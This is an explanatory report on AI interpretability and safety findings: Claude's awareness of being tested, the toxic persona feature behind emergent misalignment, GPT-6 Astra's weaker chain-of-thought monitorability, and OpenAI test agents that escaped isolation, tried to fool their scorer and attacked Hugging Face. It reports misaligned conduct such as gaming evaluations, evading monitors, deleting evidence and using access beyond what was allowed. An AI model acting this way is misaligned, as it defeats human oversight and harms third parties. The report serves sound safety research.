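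The design addresses some of the other explanations. On scenarios Anthropic calls synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so both versions read identical text and the features could not simply be reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested. The autoencoder also rebuilt the activations of different training versions about equally well, which makes drift less likely. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, where a general drift would probably have shown up too.

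The labels are less certain. No feature on the list is called "being tested", so Anthropic inferred test awareness from a group of related concepts. The inference is sensible, but it relies on features from a small set that people chose to label by hand because they found them interesting. The same top-ten lists include features for colons in data files, JavaScript code and personal storytelling, which have no obvious link to tests. The synthetic honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from training, so part of the rise may reflect the model's familiarity with that style of writing.

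Some features became less active during training. Two of the most notable had been active on harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and on prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had become better behaved, not just better at noticing tests.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the features

To find out whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed each of ten features and four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts while the model worked through 100 honeypot scenarios. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved.

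Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks much less common. Suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, but for most directions the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. When the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly, the remarks fell by less and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the chosen directions mattered and that the misbehaviour did not come just from disturbing the model.

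In one scenario, the model had been leaking a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence. Normally it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction for "testing", the model deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic took this as a hint that the model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, but acknowledged that suppressing the direction may have damaged the model's reasoning.

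The effect varied widely between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer conversations with the automated auditor, the steered model complied with harmful instructions more often, but it did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. It collected 1,000 answers from the earlier version, because the final one mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted whether behaviour was good or bad only slightly better than chance. So strongly steering these features can change what the model does, but ordinary differences in their activity explain little of the normal variation in its behaviour.

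The researchers concluded that test awareness accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. They said they did not yet understand the mechanism. The model may not be trying to fool the evaluators, since recognising a test might just make it pay more attention to its ethical principles. The researchers also could not rule out that the directions they suppressed represented good conduct itself as well as test awareness. They had found no increase in features for deception or secrecy, but described the experiments as "far from airtight".

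Anthropic released the model with these questions open. One of its main reassurances was that the steered model was no worse than its predecessors, even in the worst cases tried. This is useful to a decision maker because it does not depend on knowing the cause. But the margin was thin on the honeypots. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios, and with 100 scenarios, chance could easily produce a difference of two or three. The result also sets no upper limit on misbehaviour in real use, because the steering may have left some of the model's test awareness in place. The reassurance was much stronger in the research sabotage scenarios, since Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40% of them.

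### The same measure in 2026

Later Claude system cards still report test awareness, but their figures do not form a single series. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic found that suppressing the relevant directions modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might help with misuse more readily in real conditions than in tests, or reasoning about whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that reasoning would also happen in real use. Only the first explanation would mean that the tests had made the model look safer than it is. Zvi thought it should not be difficult to test which was right.

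A rise in the count can also have an ordinary cause. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being evaluated than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. Someone who saw only the 30% figure would probably have concluded that the model had become more suspicious.

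A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the model expressed more test awareness than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed less. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong. Anthropic may have been right, but a decision maker who receives only the preferred figure cannot know that the two measurements conflicted.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In the system card for Mythos 5, it reported significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always express in words, and introduced new, more detailed measurements. These make comparison with older models harder unless researchers also rerun the old measurements. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that test awareness is "more prevalent than we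 believe" among its limitations.

The increase continued into November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict, which was much the same concern as with Sonnet 4.5 more than a year earlier.

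Some outside accounts claim more than the measurements support. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of Claude translates another's activations into ordinary sentences. The translations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real sessions. The article concludes that Claude has different "cognitive states" for testing and for production. But the two figures come from different inputs, and benchmark problems look like tests, so the same model in the same state could produce both. Separating these explanations would require giving Claude identical tasks with and without the signs of a test.

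### The feature that rose with bad advice

The researchers studying Claude looked for the cause of a change that training had produced. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI caused the change they studied. They built on a finding by Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

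Wang and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and others on correct advice. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. The copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned in this way.

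The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after the bad training. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose on the 44 questions and kept the 1,000 that stood out.
2. They steered the original model towards each of the 1,000 to see which ones produced malicious answers.
3. They narrowed these down to the ten with the strongest effect and steered the badly trained models away from them, to see whether the malicious answers became rarer.
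4. They read the texts on which the ten features were most active and gave each a label.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the badly trained models away from it suppressed such answers. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

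The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training texts. Bad advice is easier to produce in the voice of a character who would give it, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then appears in answers on other subjects. A separate experiment fits this account: when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

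Retraining on fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed nearly all the malicious answers from a model that had been trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to programming. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

### Could the feature serve as an early warning?

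The study's strongest practical claim is that the toxic persona feature becomes more active before misbehaviour appears. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature was clearly more active with only 5% bad data, when their evaluation still found no malicious answers. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The small model described earlier, which Kaplan trained on partly harmful medical advice, showed a similar pattern.

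Another of OpenAI's models is better evidence that a warning can be useful, because the reading picked up a problem that the main misalignment evaluation missed. The researchers trained the model to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on that evaluation, but the toxic persona feature had become more active, and other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

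As with testers' doubts before a launch, the value of such an alarm depends on how often it is false. The healthy comparison models were trained on correct advice and secure code, but training a model to write better crime fiction or satire might also make a feature that responds to villains more active, without making the model dangerous.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and another model could easily recognise it. The training was short and narrow, so the feature they were looking for was likely to be among those that changed most. Normal training lasts longer and changes much more at once.

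OpenAI's researchers also tried to find the features without the 44 questions, by comparing activity only on the training data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. That is impressive, but someone would have to read the 100 labels and decide which were worrying. The researchers did not know how well they could then identify which features caused misbehaviour without having already seen that misbehaviour.

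### From a changed feature to a cause

A changed feature is a step between the cause of a shift, such as new training data, and the resulting behaviour. Finding it can show how the cause worked without identifying that cause. Wang and colleagues could say that bad advice had strengthened the toxic persona because they had supplied the advice. Anthropic started from the behaviour, found features that had grown during training, and could only say what it expected had made them grow.

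Even so, such readings can shorten the search for a cause. If a feature for fictional content has risen, a team can find when in training the rise began and list what the model was learning then. The team can then retrain a smaller model without the suspect data and see whether both the feature and the behaviour return to their earlier levels. OpenAI did not report running this test in its goblin investigation.

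One weakness of feature labels is that someone has to guess them from example texts. A newer method, the "Jacobian lens", reduces this weakness by basing the label on what an activation does to the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. It identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

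The lens has limits as a way of finding causes. An effect that holds on average may be absent from the conversation under investigation. The method also concentrates on concepts the model could put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that most of a model's processing is of another kind. The lens might miss a habit that works through this other processing, such as a slight preference for one phrase. Anthropic's introduction to the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts with the part of human thinking that people can describe. An outside explainer, *J-Space*, cautions that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

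A reading can be useful for monitoring even if it explains nothing. According to *Section 4b* by hugobowne, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts during the training of Mythos Preview and monitored them using features for deception, reward hacking (cheating to raise the training score), test awareness and distress. A feature used this way only has to direct people to the transcripts most worth reading, where they can judge the behaviour themselves. It would need much stronger support to count as proof of what the model intended.

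Researchers disagree about how useful these methods will become. Wang and colleagues became more optimistic during their study because sparse autoencoders quickly gave them hypotheses they could test. Anthropic recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of pre-release safety testing. If a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, as OpenAI later reported of GPT-6 Astra, there will be more reason to examine its internals.

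The same studies support the more cautious view. Anthropic's features predicted ordinary behaviour only weakly. Wang and colleagues wrote that they had a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that researchers might have to trace how groups of features interact. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness in that model and that its evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

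The cautious view is the better guide for decision makers on present evidence. Internal readings have identified mechanisms under favourable conditions and given reason to doubt reassuring test scores, but in neither case did they reveal an unknown cause without other evidence.

### What "deception" means on a feature label

Feature labels can mislead someone who has not seen how researchers assign them. Researchers know that a "deception" feature, for example, tends to be active on text related to deception, whoever is deceiving whom. It may be active because the model is reading about a con artist, warning a user about a fraudulent email, or explaining why it refuses to lie. If a safety report says that the feature's activity rose by 40%, most readers will think the model lies more, when it may only be reading or writing about deception more often.

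The name "toxic persona" leaves out much of what the feature does. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering towards a sarcasm feature did. The toxic persona feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, particularly those that ask the model to play a character. A high reading might therefore come from the user's request rather than a lasting change in the model.

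The percentage is also easy to misread. A 40% rise in a feature's score does not mean 40% more of any behaviour, because the score has no natural unit. Researchers often average the score over all the tokens in a text, so adding a long passage of routine emails to a scenario can lower the average even if the model's response to the suspicious part is unchanged.

Labels that suggest emotions or motives are especially easy to misread. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, lists "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "strategic manipulation" among the features that Anthropic examined in Mythos Preview. The guilt feature might also activate on a confession in a novel. In its summary of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its analyses indicated the model "is aware" that some of its actions are transgressive. If the evidence consists of readings like these, it would be safer to say that features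 associated with wrongdoing were active while the model took those actions.

For the invented 40% rise, an accurate report could read: "On the same 500 prompts, a feature that is usually active on text about deception was 40% more active in the new version. We have not yet tested whether the new version misleads users more often." The reader then knows what the researchers measured and which test to ask for next.

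News reports about Sonnet 4.5 had a similar difficulty. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model "often understands when it's being tested", which suggests a new ability, although the UK institute had found the model no better than earlier ones at identifying tests when asked. Transformer's headline, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, was equally strong, but the article explained that the results did not suggest the model was secretly misaligned. A note to a decision maker could still have been short: "In artificial safety tests, this model mentions being tested much more often than earlier ones. When we suppressed related features, it misbehaved in up to 9% of one set of scenarios, about as often as its predecessor. We do not know which part of its training caused the change, or how it would behave in a real situation as serious as the tests."

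## GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor: a reported fall with a disputed cause

Most of a chain of thought is ordinary English, unlike the features inside a model, which need interpreting. Developers therefore use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Investigators also relied on them to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that this monitoring worked less well on Astra than on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that Astra behaved better, but poorer monitoring makes that harder to confirm. OpenAI was still investigating why monitoring had become harder.

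### Measuring what a monitor misses

The simplest measure of monitorability is a monitor's recall, the share of real cases it flags. If a model cheats on 100 programming tasks and the monitor flags 80 of them, recall is 0.8. To calculate this, researchers have to know about the 20 cases the monitor missed. They can find those cases in a test by checking the finished code, but in live use they see only the flags.

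A monitor that flagged every task would have perfect recall and be useless. OpenAI's researchers therefore multiply recall by the true negative rate, the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability* they call the product g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor with a recall of 0.8 that clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. If its score falls to 0.64, recall may have dropped to 0.71, or recall may be unchanged while the monitor clears only 80% of innocent cases. A lower score therefore does not always mean that more misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

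The score also depends on the monitor. In its main comparison, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, though Sol was also one of the two models being compared. Sol may be better at interpreting reasoning in its own style than Astra's. Repeating the tests with an unrelated monitor would show how much this matters.

### A fall that came mostly from shorter reasoning

OpenAI tried monitors that saw only the reasoning, monitors that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw everything, but higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI plots the results as curves and gives no single figure for the overall fall.

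Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and were more often empty or nearly empty. On several sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when researchers compared longer chains of equal length. On two sets, the gap remained because information the researchers had planted changed Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave other reasons for them.

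Comparing reasoning chains of equal length helps locate the fall in monitorability but understates its size in use, because Astra writes much less than Sol at the same "medium" effort setting. At that setting, Astra's monitorability scores were lower on almost every set of tasks. When instructed to avoid notice in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how well models solve maths problems without written reasoning and how well they follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Both abilities could make monitoring harder. On the maths problems, Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of these problems in training. Astra followed the instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, and Sol did so in 48%. The institute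 did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### Four possible causes

The result was a surprise because six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 had followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3% of the time, and that reinforcement learning had made other models worse at this. Astra got better at it during reinforcement learning. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The 0.3% figure is for longer chains, which are harder to control, but this does not affect the comparison between Sol and Astra, which uses the same range of chain lengths for both.

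**Greater general ability** is one proposed explanation, since a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave this explanation when Astra came out, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also expected monitoring to become harder whatever the architecture.

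Some evidence for this appeared in November. Pachocki and 14 colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. OpenAI's perplexity figures, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 after years of little change. The timing fits this explanation, but much else changed between those models.

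A cleaner test would compare models that differ in perplexity but share an architecture and later training, and measure how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in each. The November study comes close, but it measured unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought, which it describes as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

**Recurrent depth.** A language model passes text through a stack of layers before it writes each token. With recurrent depth, the output of a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once per token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example with four layers, where the data go through layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. This makes eight steps instead of four, and the extra steps produce no text for a monitor to read.

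Developers use the method because it needs less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less. Many of the critics he describes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Astral Codex Ten, the argument is that looping through layers is no worse for safety than adding more layers, which developers had done for years without protest. This is a good answer to the fear that Astra does very long stretches of hidden reasoning. But it does not rule out the architecture as a cause of the fall, since extra depth of either kind allows more unwritten reasoning. The comparison with GPT-4 also does not show how much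 deeper Astra is than Sol, which was easier to monitor.

OpenAI was more specific in the system card, where it said it was "quite confident" that the change in Astra's control over its reasoning was "not differentially due to any architectural changes". That statement does not cover reasoning the model does without writing it down. In November, Pachocki and colleagues, including Korbak, reported that some architectural changes do improve such reasoning. Korbak had said in September that the architecture was not responsible. The September statement and the November finding can both be true if the architecture affects how much a model can do without writing, and something else affects its control over what it writes.

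OpenAI could test the disputed cause by training two small models that differ only in looping and running the same monitor on both. The system card contains no such comparison. The summary of the November study refers only to "some architectural changes" and does not estimate how much they contributed to Astra's fall in monitorability. Even a clear result might not show whether architecture or ability was the cause, because looping also makes a model more capable. If a looped model writes less because it is more capable, both explanations are correct.

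One possible cause is training data that discusses monitoring. Public text now includes many papers and articles about how developers read chains of thought, and a model trained on them might learn that developers read its reasoning and write differently. This is plausible, but OpenAI's system card contains no evidence for it. Researchers could test it by training two small models, one with these texts and one without.

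There is better evidence about the effect of training data written by other models. Pachocki and colleagues found that training on such text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI had suspected that the goblins arose in a similar way.

**Training pressure on the reasoning.** Penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, as in the experiment Kaplan cites. OpenAI tries to avoid this by not scoring the chain of thought, and it was "fairly confident" that Astra had faced no significant direct pressure of this kind.

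That confidence deserves only partial trust, because OpenAI had accidentally scored the reasoning of some earlier models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this had probably done little harm. An outside reviewer judged, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. The word "direct" also does not rule out other pressures. For example, a reward for solving tasks with less computation could shorten the reasoning without anyone scoring its content.

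OpenAI could check for direct pressure by searching its training records for any reward that had access to the reasoning, and for indirect pressure by training a model without rewards for brevity. The system card states OpenAI's conclusion about direct pressure but does not describe the search. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control over the reasoning. This fits what happened during Astra's training but does not show which reward was responsible.

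The best-supported explanations are greater ability and architecture for Astra's shorter reasoning, and reinforcement learning and model-written data for its greater control over that reasoning. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, which suggests the fall in monitorability was not limited to one release. But control over the reasoning may matter less than it seems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers found that models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

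Outsiders depend on OpenAI's staff for most of this evidence. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October. Korbak believes he was dismissed for his warnings about monitorability. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

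### What half as many flags can mean

OpenAI's most quoted evidence that Astra behaves better comes from a replay of its employees' past programming tasks. On the same 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times with Sol and 34 times with Astra, a 53% drop. The difference of 39 is almost four times its standard error of about 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But OpenAI states that it judged misbehaviour in this replay from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought had become less informative.

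Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of incidents multiplied by recall. The change in incidents is therefore

$$\frac{\text{incidents}_{\text{Astra}}}{\text{incidents}_{\text{Sol}}} = \frac{\text{flags}_{\text{Astra}}}{\text{flags}_{\text{Sol}}} \times \frac{\text{recall}_{\text{Sol}}}{\text{recall}_{\text{Astra}}}$$

The following recall values are invented. Suppose that the monitor catches 0.9 of Sol's incidents. If it caught only 0.45 of Astra's, the flags would halve even though the two models misbehaved equally often. If it caught 0.8 of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that incidents had fallen to

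$$0.5 \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 56\%$$

of their earlier number. The same count of flags is thus compatible with no improvement and with a large one.

False alarms could distort the comparison in the other direction. If the monitor wrongly flagged one innocent task in 5,000, about 11 of each model's flags would be mistakes. That would leave 62 genuine flags for Sol and 23 for Astra, a fall of 63%.

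Recall for the behaviour in question is unlikely to have fallen by half. The production monitor covers actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that one layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring uses activations. Monitoring is weaker in subtler cases, such as deliberately poor work, where the actions may look like an honest mistake.

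OpenAI also has evidence that depends less on reading the reasoning. In simulated office work, without special instructions about when to ask permission, Astra caused harmful outcomes in 3.4% of tests and Sol in 18.8%. When a warning blocked its way, Astra tried to get round it in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol. These results make it more likely that behaviour really improved.

Other results are less reassuring. The AI Security Institute found that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of one set of simulated cybersecurity tests, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's greater skill may explain part of that difference. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. In the replay of programming tasks, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI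 excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs and still found 57% fewer serious flags. That check has the same limitation as the original count, because a model that writes less may also leave out its suspicion that it is being tested.

Serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's programming tasks has probably fallen, but the 53% figure is the fall in flags, not in incidents. To estimate the fall in incidents, OpenAI would need to test the monitor on known cases of the same kinds of misbehaviour from both models and report how many it caught. The system card does not give that figure alongside the flag counts.

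### From "has decreased" to "private thoughts"

OpenAI published two descriptions of the change on the same day, one stronger than the other. *Safety overview* (2026) says monitorability "has decreased" and lists this fifth of seven points, after better alignment and wider monitoring. The system card's detailed section calls the fall "a substantial decrease" and adds that, if similar falls continue, OpenAI would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

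An untrained reader would probably conclude from the overview that the model is safer, with one modest drawback. OpenAI writes there that its findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which researchers push the model to evade monitors. That is a fair caution about evasion, but the detailed section reports a fall in ordinary tests too. The overview also reports the halved flags two points before the fall in monitorability, without connecting the two.

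If the same reader got as far as the detailed section of a very long technical document, they would learn that an important safety tool has weakened. They would also find OpenAI's promise not to accept worse monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned. As Gizmodo noted, OpenAI does not say what the limit is, so a regulator cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

Journalists used stronger words, as in the title of The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The article reported that OpenAI was confident the architecture had not caused the fall, although OpenAI had expressed that confidence only about Astra's control over its reasoning. The article also presented the AI Security Institute's review as confirmation, although the institute had measured related abilities and made no claim about monitorability overall. The title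 of Chivers's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) could lead readers to believe that the model keeps secrets on purpose, which a shorter chain of thought does not show.

OpenAI complained of undue alarm before most of these articles appeared. On 1 September, The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of needlessly alarming safety researchers. They said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had written in response to the report that, if it was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) included the condition that the report was true, but Gizmodo left it out.

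Pachocki's complaint was reasonable about the architecture, because Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems. But two days later OpenAI itself reported a substantial fall in monitorability. Pachocki had denied that the architecture was making monitoring harder, but he had never denied that monitoring was getting harder. Someone who missed that distinction could easily have taken his complaint as assurance that monitoring still worked as well as before.

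The critics and the company also had more in common than the coverage suggested. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which asked developers to report changes like this one. The paper, which Greenblatt and Korbak also co-wrote, warned that the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile.

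Financial Express gave one of the clearer explanations for general readers. It wrote that researchers may be less confident that the visible reasoning gives a complete picture, and that this does not mean Astra routinely deceives users. But it reported the halving of flags as separate good news, without explaining that poorer monitoring could itself reduce the number of flags.

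## Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face: what outside investigators could establish

In July 2026, less than two months before OpenAI released Astra, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a language model that worked on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. From that reasoning, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, learned a good deal about the agents' goals, but very little about how training had made the agents willing to attack a company to achieve them.

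### The attack

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs.

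OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and they found ways onto the internet. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would check whether they had used the specified weakness. They started looking for ways to fool it.

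On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and by the next afternoon hundreds of agents had joined an attack on the company. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The agents had misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

### Three people and six days

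Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The outside investigators worked from 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens.

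The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

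Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw just one transcript from before the July tests. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May and went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, both of which fell outside the agreed dates.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They could read what its copies had written, but they could not test whether changing one condition would change the behaviour.

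The investigators' view of the incident depended heavily on which transcripts they had. By the second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this set missed, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI then ran a simple search for transcripts of agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200, including some the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the likely author of 99.

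The investigators concluded that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The sample supports this conclusion, because if the true share were exactly 95%, only about 4% of such samples would contain at most one message that those agents were not responsible for.

### What they could count

The firmest findings are counts. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

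Even these numbers depend on the counting method. When the investigators built a second list of messages from the transcripts, it contained about 110,000, probably because it included posts that had failed. The figure of 700 also depends on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. It read every transcript and marked the agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly intended to help the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

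The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. They report that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They did not systematically compare agents that used the board with agents that never found it, so the counts do not show how likely any one agent was to join.

### What the agents were after

The investigators defined an agent's motive as the purpose stated in its written reasoning. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and list every reason each agent gave.

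| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Sol also assigned each agent a main reason, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked and less by stealing answers.

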